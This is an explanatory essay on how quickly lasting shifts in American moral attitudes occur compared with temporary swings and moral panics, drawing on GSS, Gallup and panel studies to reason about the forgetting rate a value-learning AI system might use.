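# How fast lasting moral change happens compared with fads and moral panics, and whether those speeds can set a value learner's forgetting rate

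## How moral attitudes are tracked over time, and what it means for a learner to forget

Moral attitudes are people's judgments about which conduct is acceptable and how different groups deserve to be treated. In the United States, survey organizations have put the same moral questions to samples of the public for more than fifty years, and since the early 2000s psychologists have added timed tests of less deliberate reactions. Some of the recorded shifts lasted for decades, while others disappeared within a year or two. Sociologists have long cared about this difference, and it also matters for the design of value learners, which are AI systems that use people's choices, ratings or statements to estimate what they value.

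If a value learner gives nearly all the weight to recent evidence, its estimate of the public's moral views will shift with every fad and moral panic. If it counts evidence from twenty years ago almost as much as this year's, the estimate will reflect views the public has since given up. How quickly old evidence should lose weight therefore depends on how fast lasting changes move compared with temporary ones, if the two do differ in speed. Both speeds have to be measured with surveys and tests, whose errors can look like changes of opinion.

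### The instruments and their errors

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. NORC repeats a core of questions in every round, as far as possible in the same words. Some come from older polls, so researchers can follow certain opinions for up to 80 years, according to NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021).

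Most GSS rounds are cross-sections, in which NORC interviews a fresh sample of people. A series of cross-sections shows how the population's average changes, but not which people changed their minds. If approval of a practice rises from 40% to 45%, 5% of the population may have switched to approving, or 25% may have switched to approving while 20% switched the other way. Distinguishing these cases requires a panel, in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly. Between 2006 and 2014, NORC ran three panels, each interviewed three times at two-year intervals, and in 2020 it reinterviewed people from its 2016 and 2018 samples. However, some panel members drop out, and repeated questioning can itself draw attention to a topic.

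Gallup's Values and Beliefs poll is smaller and more frequent. Every year since 2001, the company has asked Americans whether each behavior on a list, now 20 items long, is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup (2026) reports a margin of sampling error of ±4 percentage points for the 1,001 telephone interviews of May 2026. The margin on a difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points, so a five-point change from one year to the next may be due to chance.

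Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviors fell by six to nine points in the year to 2026. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* (2025) puts acceptance of gambling at 63% in 2025, so its fall to 57% only just exceeds the margin of error. The drop for birth control, from 90% to 83%, is harder to attribute to chance because sampling error is smaller for percentages near 0 or 100. But all 20 comparisons use the same two samples, so one unusual sample could have moved several of them together.

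Sampling error averages out over many polls. The effect of a change in method does not. Up to 2018 NORC's interviewers mostly questioned people face to face, with response rates well above 50%. The pandemic pushed the 2021 round onto the web, where the response rate was 17.4%. NORC warns that several kinds of error may have shifted at once:

- Measurement: web respondents no longer had an interviewer who could record a "don't know" on opinion questions.
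- Non-response: Black respondents made up 12.3% of the unweighted sample, down from 16.4% in 2018.
- Coverage: households themselves picked the adult with the most recent birthday, where interviewers used to list everyone and draw one person at random.
- Sampling: as in any survey, chance decided who was in the sample.

NORC weights the answers to match census totals for traits such as age, race and education. This weighting cannot correct for differences in outlook between people who answer and otherwise similar people who don't.

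Since 2022 the GSS has combined face-to-face, web and telephone interviews. NORC randomly assigned people to be offered either the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first, and it reports that both sequences gave equivalent estimates. This supports the present design but leaves open whether either sequence matches the older face-to-face rounds. NORC's *What's New in 2024* still cautions that departures from the historical trend in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from the method.

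Pew Research Center, a polling organization that moved most of its American surveys from the telephone to a web panel between about 2014 and 2020, has measured how the survey method affects answers. In 2014 it randomly assigned people to one of the two methods and asked whether gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination. On the telephone 62% said yes, compared with 48% online, so the method alone produced a 14-point gap. Some questions are less sensitive to the method. In a 2017 experiment, approval of the 2010 health care law was 48% by either method. Where Pew has strong evidence that the switch caused a break in a series, it drops the older figures and starts the series again. A learner that kept averaging across the break would include the artificial step in its estimate, and no forgetting rate would filter it out, because the step never reverses.

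Smaller changes to a questionnaire can have effects of similar size. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of respondents favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives, but 44% favored letting doctors assist such patients in committing suicide. Question order also matters. In 2003, 45% supported legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of marriage when the question came just after one about same-sex marriage, and 37% when it did not.

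The sociologist Tom Smith, who directed the GSS, examined its largest jumps between 1972 and 1991 in *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994). Out of about 2,600 intervals between surveys, 36 showed a change of at least 10 points in one year or 15 in two. Smith attributed 10 of the 36 to measurement, mostly to a question's position in the interview, and two more to a mixture of measurement and events. He assigned these causes after the fact and allowed that some might be wrong. The share also applies only to extreme jumps, where we would expect more measurement artifacts. Still, it suggests that a learner given raw survey results should be most suspicious of the largest changes.

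Unlike all these surveys, Project Implicit has volunteers take the Implicit Association Test (IAT) on its website. The IAT is a timed sorting task that measures how quickly people associate a social group with good or bad words. A person's associations may differ from what they would say is right or wrong. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, which covers 2007 to 2020, used more than 7.1 million tests of implicit and explicit attitudes taken by American visitors, so its sampling error is close to zero.

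Visitors to the site are self-selected. Among the roughly one million people in 13 countries whose data went into *Cultural variation in age perceptions and developmental transitions*, the average age was 27 and two thirds were women. A constant skew would distort the measured level of an attitude but leave its trend usable. However, the mix of visitors also changes. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 began, the average age of participants rose from 32 to 40 and they described themselves as slightly more liberal, according to *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*. So a dip in measured bias at that time could reflect new visitors as easily as changed attitudes. *Legacies of Hate*, a study of places with a history of Ku Klux Klan activity, faced a similar objection and answered it by partly reproducing its findings in a separate survey that did not depend on visitors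 to the site. That supports comparisons between places more than it supports trends, because analysts of trends have to model the changing mix of visitors along with the attitudes.

### What counts as a lasting change

A durable change is a shift in a population's attitude that outlasts the events that accompanied it. A transient swing is a shift after which the attitude returns most of the way to its earlier level or trend. Smith records a clear transient swing in support for legal homosexual relations, which rose from 35% in 1988 to 47% in 1989 and was back at 36% in 1991. Smith found no explanation for the swing, and answers about the morality of homosexuality barely moved in the same years.

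A fad is a practice or opinion that spreads quickly and is soon abandoned. It needs no enemy and no sense of danger, and in that it differs from a moral panic, which is a sudden, widely shared and disproportionate alarm about a group or practice said to threaten society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term known in 1972 with a study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five marks by which to recognize a panic, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, summarizes:

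- Concern: worry about the behavior of some group rises, and shows in opinion polls, media coverage or lobbying.
- Hostility: people come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: society at large, or a sizable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportionality: the concern exceeds what the actual harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts quickly and subsides quickly.

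Polls can measure the first three. Judging disproportionality requires an independent estimate of the harm, which people in the middle of a panic rarely have or accept. In the American campaign about missing children in the early 1980s, activists claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year, and journalists began to attack such figures only around 1985. A learner would face the same difficulty, because people can give the same answers during a justified alarm as during an exaggerated one.

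If volatility, in the sense of a quick end, is part of the definition of a moral panic, then panics are short partly because researchers don't apply the term to alarms that persist. But the usage isn't strict. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) includes both a brief scare about freeway shootings in Los Angeles in the late 1980s and the European witch-craze of the 16th and 17th centuries. Garland also points out that panics can leave behind laws and agencies that outlast the alarm.

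Much of what rises and falls in a panic is salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds, rather than their moral judgment of it. Pollsters track salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Smith found that the share naming a given problem can change by more than 20 percentage points within a month and by 35 to 45 points in six months. These changes can happen without anyone changing a moral judgment. A learner that measured how much people value something by how often they mention it would pick up these movements in full.

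Whether a change counts as durable depends on how long one waits before judging it. Attitudes to religion worsened after scandals involving American television preachers in 1987 and 1988. An abstract in NORC's *Social Change Reports* says that about a third of the decline had been reversed by 1990, and describes the decline as apparently short-lived. But about two thirds of it remained, so an observer in 1990 could equally have called it lasting. Longer records reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Implicit Attitudes Can Change Over the Long Term*, the psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji spoke of "long-term durable change" in implicit attitudes, based on thirteen years of data, from 2004 to 2016. Any claim of durability needs to specify such a period. A change that began last year cannot yet have passed a ten-year test, but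 the learner has to give it some weight in the meantime.

### How a learner discounts old evidence

The usual way to do this is to multiply the weight of all existing evidence by a fixed number between 0 and 1 at each time step. This number is the forgetting factor, λ. Evidence that is k steps old then has the weight λ^k. "Forgetting" refers only to these weights, and the old data may well remain in storage. If the learner is estimating an average and has been running for a long time, the whole procedure comes down to one line:

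new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest result

Two quantities make λ easier to interpret. The half-life, h, is the age at which evidence has lost half its weight. Setting λ^h = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives h = ln 2 / (−ln λ). The effective memory is the sum of all the weights, 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9 per year and one survey a year, a five-year-old survey has 0.59 times the weight of the newest one, and a ten-year-old survey has 0.35 times. The half-life is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6 years. The effective memory is 10, so all the surveys together weigh as much as ten new ones, and the latest accounts for a tenth of the estimate. With λ = 0.5 per year, the half-life is one year, the effective memory is 2, and the latest survey accounts for half the estimate. The value of λ depends on the time step, so a learner with monthly data would need λ ≈ 0.991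 per month to forget at the same pace as λ = 0.9 per year.

With a sliding window, the learner gives full weight to the last W results and none to older ones. A ten-year window has the same total weight as λ = 0.9, but the two rules respond differently both to a permanent rise of 10 points and to a 10-point rise that lasts for a single survey.

| Rule (one survey a year) | Permanent rise: points absorbed after 1, 5 and 10 surveys | One-survey rise: points in the estimate at once, 5 years later and 10 years later |
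|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 1.0, 4.1, 6.5 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.0, 9.7, 10.0 | 5.0, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Ten-year window | 1.0, 5.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 |

The window's estimate catches up completely after ten years, while the learner with λ = 0.9 is still 3.5 points short. But the window gives the one-year disturbance full weight for ten years and then drops it all at once, so the estimate jumps in a year when opinion may not have moved.

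Gallup recorded a temporary drop in the share of Americans who thought the country's moral values were getting worse, from 81% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, before it returned to 80% in 2026. Suppose a learner's estimate stood at 81% in 2024. With λ = 0.5, it would have dropped to 73.5% in 2025 and recovered only to about 77% in 2026. With λ = 0.9, it would have dropped to 79.5% and stayed there, close to the 2026 survey figure. If the drop had lasted, the learner with λ = 0.5 would have done better. The 2025 survey alone could not have shown whether it would last, because a lasting shift and a temporary one can produce the same first reading. The best λ therefore depends on how large lasting changes usually are compared with temporary ones.

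## How many points a year lasting shifts in survey answers move

Researchers usually measure the speed of opinion change in percentage points per year. If approval of a practice rises from 40% to 51% over ten years, it has moved 1.1 points a year. Smith found the same average speed in a census of GSS attitude questions, but that average leaves out the many series that had no steady trend.

### Steady trends

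Smith classed a series as constant when its surveys differed by no more than chance would produce, and as linear when a straight line accounted for the differences. Some series followed a line only in part, with further ups and downs around it. The rest moved significantly but in no single direction. Smith classified 137 GSS series this way, covering 15 years on average, and later 455 series from 1936 to 1985 on questions with a liberal and a conservative side.

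| Pattern | 137 GSS series | 455 liberal/conservative series |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 34% | 10% |
| Linear | 26% | 24% |
| Partly linear | 15% | 55% |
| Irregular | 26% | 11% |
| Average speed of linear change | 1.1 points a year | 1.3 points a year |

The two columns differ partly because of the choice of questions. Opinion in the decades after the Second World War moved mostly in a liberal direction, and most strongly on race relations and women's rights, according to an abstract in NORC's list of reports. A collection of liberal/conservative questions will therefore contain more trends than a general one. The average speeds are still close. Very fast trends were rare, with only 6% of the linear GSS series moving by more than 2.5 points a year.

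The average of 1.1 points a year covers only the 41% of GSS series that were at least partly linear. If the others had no net trend, the average over all 137 would be about 0.45 points a year. In a short series with modest samples, only a fairly steep trend is statistically significant, so some slow trends will have been classed as constant, and leaving them out raises the 1.1-point average.

In *An Almost Generation of Attitude Change As Captured in the GSS*, Davis (1997) found slower change across 51 questions chosen to cover the survey's main themes, from family roles and race relations to sexual morality and trust. He pooled the surveys of 1972 to 1994 into five periods. Between the first period and the last, the median question moved by 6 points, or about 0.3 points a year. A quarter of the questions moved by 11 points or more, or at least 0.6 a year. White respondents' support for laws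 against housing discrimination moved fastest, by 29 points, or 1.5 a year. Davis divided the answers to each question in whatever way gave the largest overall change, so these speeds are more likely too high than too low.

The same items appear to move faster over shorter spans. Among the 42 items with detectable change, the median shift between consecutive periods, about five years apart, was roughly 3 points. Four such shifts in the same direction would have added up to 12 points. The total of 6 is lower partly because it includes nine items that hardly moved and partly because some shifts reversed. Support for legalizing marijuana rose by 12 points between the early and late 1970s, one of the nine largest shifts Davis recorded, but by the early 1990s it was slightly below where it had started.

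Both authors measured change as a share of everyone interviewed. In a comment published with Smith's article, the sociologist Allen Barton objected that many respondents may have no real opinion and answer more or less at random. Their answers cancel out, which makes the average look stable. Barton cites an estimate that the share of people with real attitudes ranged from 40% on foreign policy questions to 80% on school busing. If only 40% of people have an opinion on a question, a shift of 1.1 points in the whole population is a shift of 2.75 points among those who do. A value learner that gave more weight to people with consistent answers could therefore encounter faster change than the published trends suggest. Smith replied that collective opinion can be real and stable even when individual answers fluctuate, which doesn't contradict Barton's point about speed.

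### The largest jumps

The 36 largest jumps Smith found were all at least 10 points, much larger than the yearly movement in lasting shifts. Measurement explained some of these jumps, and Smith traced most of the others to events.

| Cause, according to Smith | Jumps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 14 | Confidence in the military rose by 27 points in 1990–91, with the Gulf War |
| Measurement | 10 | Confidence in education shifted by about 18 points in 1974–75, with a change in question order |
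| Long-term trends | 4 | Approval of suicide in case of an incurable disease rose by 10.5 points in 1989–90 |
| Political and business cycles | 4 | Confidence in the executive branch rose by 15 points in 1976–77, when a new president took office |
| Events and measurement together | 2 | The view that people don't care about others shifted by 11 points in 1973–74, with Watergate and an effect of question order |
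| Unexplained | 2 | Confidence in education fell by 12 points in 1977–78 |

Thirteen of the 36 jumps come from one group of questions about how much confidence respondents have in the people running 13 institutions. Smith considers these questions close to performance ratings, which follow an institution's latest successes and scandals. Half of the jumps that measurement cannot explain concern foreign affairs or the military. Conditions in those areas can change within weeks, and the public has to rely on the media and political leaders because few people experience the events themselves.

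Many of these jumps were temporary. Support for more defense spending rose by about 15 points a year between 1978 and 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, then fell back just as fast by 1982. Attitudes tied to the economy also tended to return to earlier levels. Support for more welfare spending fell from 25% to 14% between 1975 and 1976, as a recession ended. Other jumps lasted longer. Belief in the quality of the armed forces rose from 53% in 1982 to 69% in 1983 and was 72% in 1984.

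Only three of the 36 jumps clearly concern what people should be free to do or how groups should be treated. A fourth, in how warmly people rated Jews, followed a change in the interviewers' instructions. One of the three was an unexplained shift in opinion on divorce law. The other two were ordinary trends plus sampling error. Support for opening segregated social clubs to all races rose from 56% to 66% between 1985 and 1986. Smith's fitted line for 1977 to 1991 gives 57.4% and 59.3% for those two surveys, a rise of 1.9 points, so the first survey came out a little low and the second rather high. The jump in approval of suicide shown in the table is similar, with a real rise of about 2 points that year.

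Moral questions can still respond quickly to an event. After the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973 established a right to abortion, approval of legal abortion rose by 6 to 8 points on each of six GSS questions within a year. The rise occurred only among the 85% of respondents who had heard of the decision. These changes fall below Smith's threshold, so the list of 36 does not show how common such responses are. The list suggests that moral opinion rarely jumps by 10 points in a year, but Smith does not say how many of the 2,600 intervals belong to moral questions, so we cannot calculate a rate.

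A second limit is that Smith's series cover about 15 years on average, so a swing that takes 30 years to rise and fall back can look like a steady trend. When Smith later extended the liberal/conservative collection to 493 series, only 52 were irregular, and most of those showed trivial variation or changes in wording. This is good evidence that opinion does not swing erratically from year to year, but weaker evidence that the steady trends were permanent.

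### Longer records

Hout (2020) later compared 276 GSS items, each asked at least four times over at least 20 years, in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*. The published version, *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022), has 283. Hout measured change by how well the year of the interview and the person's year of birth together predict that person's answer. The median correlation, R, was 0.18. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between respondents' answers that the two dates account for, about 3% for a typical item.

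The largest changes were in behavior, such as retiring, marrying, reading a newspaper and using a computer. Among attitudes, approval of same-sex marriage ranked first, with an R of 0.40, or 16% of the differences. Next came free speech for a gay man, the morality of same-sex relations and free speech for an atheist. Legalizing marijuana, rejecting traditional gender roles and accepting a Black in-law also ranked high. Answers on some of the most bitterly disputed issues hardly moved. Abortion ranked 237th and gun regulation 251st, which led Hout to conclude that change and conflict are separate. Intense debate about an issue therefore doesn't indicate that a learner should forget old evidence on it faster.

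Hout found significant change in all 283 variables, whereas Smith had classed a third of the GSS series as constant. The two results are compatible because Hout had up to 64,000 respondents per question and 46 years of surveys, enough to detect very slow movement. Hout also counted a variable as changed if generations differed, even when the overall average stayed flat. In 69% of the variables, differences between generations outweighed change within them, which points to cohort replacement, in which younger generations gradually replace older ones.

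R has two drawbacks for setting a forgetting rate. It does not translate into points per year, and it counts a rise followed by an equal fall as change. For marijuana legalization, for example, R combines an early swing and a later rise in one number. According to Hout, support was back at about its 1970s level by 2006, after a long decline and recovery. It then rose from 36% to 65% by 2018, or 2.4 points a year.

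Support for legal abortion also swung, but with little net change, so a straight line through the whole period would miss most of the movement. *Roe* raised support in 1973. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, an analysis of GSS data, finds a conservative shift in the 1980s, a more liberal level for much of the 1990s and a sharp conservative turn around 2000. Opinion has since drifted back in a liberal direction, and support was at its highest in 2022, the last year analyzed.

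That high point comes from one of the three recent rounds that NORC warns about, because the survey method changed in 2021. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) offer some reassurance in *Public opinion trends in American society*. They followed GSS questions on well-being and confidence up to 2024 and found the same general trends when they used only face-to-face interviews. Average happiness fell from 2.19 to 2.03 on a three-point scale between 2018 and 2024. Confidence in banks, education, medicine, the press and organized religion was lower in 2024 than in 2000. Many of Smith's sudden jumps came from the confidence questions, so answers that swing in the short term can also show lasting change. But these are not moral questions, and the response rate fell from 70% in 2000 to 45% in 2024, so the speeds of moral change measured up to 2018 are still more reliable than anything the later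 rounds add.

### Approval of interracial marriage

The longest clear case of lasting change in American moral opinion comes from Gallup's polling on marriage between Black and white people. When Gallup first asked about it in 1958, 4% approved and 94% disapproved. *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports 94% approval in July 2021. Approval rose 90 points in just under 63 years, or 1.4 points a year. Most of the readings in between come from *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007).

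| Period | Approval at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1983 | 4% → 43% | 1.6 |
| 1983–1994 | 43% → 48% | 0.4 |
| 1994–1997 | 48% → 64% | 6.8 |
| 1997–2002 | 64% → 65% | 0.2 |
| 2002–2004 | 65% → 76% | 5.5 |
| 2004–2013 | 76% → 87% | 1.2 |
| 2013–2021 | 87% → 94% | 0.9 |

In 15 surveys, approval never fell from one survey to the next. Disapproval rose once, from 27% in 1997 to 29% in 2002, which is well within sampling error. Approval dipped slightly in some subgroups. Among Black Americans, for example, it fell from 71% in 1983 to 68% in 1994, but fewer of them were surveyed, so the sampling error was larger. Gallup twice changed its terms for the couples, from "white and colored people" to "whites and non-whites" and then to the present wording, which may have shifted the early results by a few points but could not have produced a 90-point rise.

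Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) describes the increase in approval as generally linear. This is fair over the whole period, but the pace varied. Two stretches totaling about four and a half years contributed 27 of the 90 points. Before the first, approval was 48% in both 1991 and 1994, and an observer could reasonably have thought it had stalled.

People without an opinion explain part of this. Their share grew from 7% in 1983 to 15% in 1994, while disapproval fell from 50% to 37%. Opposition was still shrinking, but many people had moved only as far as "no opinion." By 1997 their share had fallen to 9%, which accounts for 6 of the 16 points by which approval had risen. The 1994 survey may also have come out low. A straight line from 1983 to 2007 would put approval at 59% in 1994, 11 points above the actual reading. It would put approval at 62%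 in 1997, close to the 64% that Gallup measured. A learner that tracked only approval would have missed the fall in disapproval before 1994 and then registered a jump, while one that tracked all three answers could have followed a smoother change.

Speeds also differed between regions. In the South, approval rose from 33% in 1991 to 93% in 2021, or 2 points a year. In the West, it rose from 60% to 97%, or 1.2 points a year. The West had less room to rise because it started higher. The national figure must also slow, since only 6 points remain. Points per year therefore describe the middle of a trend better than its beginning or end.

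The GSS provides a rough check with a different question, whether the law should forbid such marriages. According to Davis, opposition to a ban rose by 27 points among white respondents between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. That is 1.4 points a year, although Davis adjusted the figures for how lopsided the answers were. Approval in Gallup's polls rose by only 0.9 points a year between 1972 and 1994. People plausibly stopped supporting a ban before they came to approve of the marriages, and whoever builds a learner would have to decide which of the two changes it should estimate.

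Few moral trends have gone sixty-three years without a reversal. Support for same-sex marriage rose even faster, by about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* that support among Republicans has since fallen from more than half to 37%.

### How long a trend takes to show

At speeds of about one point a year, a lasting change remains hidden in sampling error for some time. Davis notes that a typical GSS round of 1,500 interviews has an effective sample of about 1,000, meaning that it is as precise as a purely random sample of that size. For two such surveys with answers near 50%, the difference that chance alone would exceed only one time in 20 is

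1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

A trend of 1.1 points a year takes four years to reach the threshold for statistical significance. Even then, sampling error will push the measured difference below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true change has to reach about 6.3 points, which takes nearly six years.

| Speed of the trend | Years to reach 4.4 points | Years to reach 6.3 points |
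|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points a year (Davis's median item) | 15 | 21 |
| 1.1 points a year (Smith's GSS average) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.4 points a year (interracial marriage) | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 points a year (faster than 94% of Smith's linear series) | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The thresholds are lower for lopsided questions. When about 10% of people give an answer, a difference of 2.6 points is significant. But anyone who checks many questions will find some differences that are significant only by chance. If opinion had not changed in any of Smith's 2,600 intervals, about 130 of them would still have shown a significant change.

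Comparing two successive annual surveys is nearly useless for judging such a trend. The difference between them has a standard error of 2.2 points, twice the yearly change in Smith's average trend. A series rising by 1.1 points a year will therefore appear to fall in about three years out of ten.

Davis calculated how many interviews, spread over the five periods from 1972 to 1994, each of the 51 items would need for its change to just reach statistical significance.

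| Interviews needed | Items |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,000 | 16 |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 12 |
| 4,000 to 5,999 | 9 |
| 6,000 to 9,999 | 5 |
| 10,000 or more | 9 |

Davis considers the nine items in the last row constant for practical purposes. They include approval of abortion when a pregnancy endangers the woman, and the belief that most people are helpful. Davis writes that two surveys five years apart could detect the trends in the 16 items in the first row. This seems too optimistic, since the calculation uses change over some 20 years, and only about a quarter of the shifts from one period to the next reached 5 points. Davis's own summary gives a lower share for the first row, 20% of the items instead of 31%.

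A learner can detect a slow trend years sooner by fitting a line through all the surveys than by comparing two. With an effective sample of 1,000 every year, a trend of 0.3 points a year becomes just significant after 11 surveys spanning ten years, whereas two surveys would have to be 15 years apart. For a trend of 1.1 points a year, the extra surveys help little, and detection still takes about four years.

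## Whether people change their minds or generations replace each other

A population's average opinion can shift because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones, which is called cohort replacement. Sociologists call it a period effect when people of all generations change their answers at about the same time. The steady trends in the GSS could come from either process or both. The difference matters to a value learner because cohort replacement is slow and rarely reverses within a few years, whereas people who have changed their minds can change them back.

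### How fast replacement can move an average

Suppose that a share r of adults dies each year and an equal share comes of age. Let D be the average opinion of the newcomers minus that of the people who died, and C the average change among everyone who stayed. The population's average then changes by

r × D + (1 − r) × C

The first term is cohort replacement and the second is change within cohorts. If adult life lasts 50 to 60 years, roughly 2% of adults are replaced each year, so r = 0.02 is a reasonable assumption. If 60% of the newcomers approve of a practice and 30% of the dead did, replacement raises approval by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year. Even if every newcomer approved and none of the dead had, approval would rise by only 2 points a year, so any faster change requires people to change their minds.

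The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example from the GSS in which C was close to zero. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. Forty-seven years later only about a quarter did, although views within each birth cohort had barely changed. In 1972, 55% of people born before 1928 supported a ban, compared with 25% of those aged 26 or younger. With r = 0.02, that 30-point gap would have lowered support by 0.6 points a year at first. The actual decline averaged 0.36 points a year, slower partly because the gap shrank as the oldest generation died out and more of the deaths came from the next one, in which only 37% had wanted a ban.

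By contrast, opinion on same-sex marriage changed mainly because people changed their minds. Between 2004 and 2019, support rose from 20% to 49% among people born from 1928 to 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980, or about 2 points a year within each generation. Given the initial 25-point gap, generational replacement would have added 0.5 points a year, so people changing their minds accounted for roughly four fifths of the shift.

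The Economist examined eight GSS questions and found that replacement outweighed changed minds on all of them except same-sex marriage and the legalization of marijuana. On average, replacement had about twice the effect of changed minds. Replacement alone would require a gap of 55 points between newcomers and the dead to produce Smith's average of 1.1 points a year, and a gap of 70 points to produce the rise in approval of interracial marriage. The gaps in the two examples were 25 and 30 points, so trends at Smith's average speed probably include some changed minds. A gap of 15 points is enough to produce the change in Davis's median item, which was 0.3 points a year.

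### Testing whether a changed answer lasts

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the three GSS panels of 2006 to 2014 to distinguish two accounts of what individuals do:

- Active updating: a person starts from the previous answer and adjusts it in response to new experiences. The change then carries over to later interviews.
- Settled disposition: a person has a stable baseline. Current events or a misunderstood question can push an answer away from it, but the next answer starts from the same baseline again.

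The test uses all three interviews of each panel and works as follows:

1. Take everyone who answered a given question in all three interviews, and call the answers y₁, y₂ and y₃.
2. Predict the third answer from the first two with the equation y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁. Here α is a constant, and β measures how predictable the third answer is at all. If people answer at random, β is 0.
3. Look at φ, the share of the predictive weight that falls on the second answer. Under a settled disposition, both earlier answers are equally good clues to the baseline, so φ is 0.5. Under pure active updating, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, so φ approaches 1.
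4. Fit the equation once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 0.5. Compare the two fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. If the fixed version wins, there is no evidence of active updating.

One example is the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. The expected share is half however much people waver. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, and will repeat the new answer 10% of the time after switching to no and 90% of the time after switching to yes, which averages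 to half.

In fact, 147 people repeated the new answer. Kiley and Vaisey treat the excess of 18 as the number who changed for good, which is less than 1% of the sample. This is probably about half the true number, because the expected 129 assumes that nobody changed for good. If x people did, and the other 257 − x were equally likely to keep or drop the new answer, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. By either estimate, most of the changed answers were temporary. Yet φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items.

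Most estimates of φ for the 183 items fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 items, about 40%, there was no evidence of active updating. Many of these concern abortion, civil liberties, race, gender or confidence in institutions. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, less than 1% of the sample permanently changed their views on most items, and no more than 5% did on any item. Lasting change would still be rare if these figures were doubled, as in the abortion example.

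Young adults were somewhat more likely to change their minds. Of the 108 items with some updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on 14 of these younger respondents updated more. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. On the other eight items, older respondents updated more. One of these was whether aging parents should live with their children, a question many people may not consider seriously until later in life.

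Answers to all six questions on gay rights showed active updating. Kiley and Vaisey link this to the issue's prominence and to the politicians who came out in favor of same-sex marriage in those years. However, confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest φ. It was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, during which a new president took office, and 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely under one president. The question's wording stayed the same, but people were judging a different administration. A learner could easily mistake the resulting change in answers for a change in values.

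The result for marijuana points to a weakness of the test. Its φ was low, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that views on legalization changed mainly through cohort replacement. But Hout's figures show support rising by 2.4 points a year between 2006 and 2018, faster than replacement could produce even with a 100-point gap between generations, so some people must have changed their minds. The test may have missed part of this because the constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone equally. Measurement error also pulls φ toward 0.5, since a mistake in one interview looks the same as a temporary change of opinion.

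### A second test on the same panels

The equation for φ only measures how well one can predict the third answer. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) therefore compares the two accounts using structural equation models, which are fitted to the means, variances and covariances of all three sets of answers at once.

The two accounts predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose answers from consecutive interviews correlate at 0.7. If people only update from their last answer, the correlation between the first and third interviews should fall to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, because changes accumulate. If people keep returning to a baseline, the correlation should still be 0.7.

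Vaisey and Kiley analyzed each panel separately. Most of the 183 items appeared in all three panels, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. For each combination, they fitted four models with active updating and two without, then used BIC to compare the best of each kind. It favored the model without updating in 71% of cases and the model with updating in 16%. In the remaining 13%, the difference was too small to favor either.

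Sixty-nine items favored settled dispositions in all three panels. Only three favored active updating every time: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, because a gun normally stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Behavior that involves other people, such as attending church, also showed more updating than private attitudes did. For questions on gender, 89% of the combinations favored settled dispositions, as did 86% for questions on civil liberties.

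So when someone answers yes in one interview and no in the next, the new answer is usually a poor guide to what that person will say later, and the average of the two tends to be a better one. People can fit the settled model without holding firm opinions, because even someone who answers almost at random gives answers that vary around a baseline that stays the same.

The result also does not rule out lasting change in the population. A trend of 1.1 points a year requires only a net 2.2% of people to switch permanently between two interviews, and fewer if generational replacement contributes. In the abortion example, 11% of respondents changed their answer over the same interval. A much larger number of temporary changes can therefore hide a lasting trend, and a sample of one or two thousand people may be too small to detect it.

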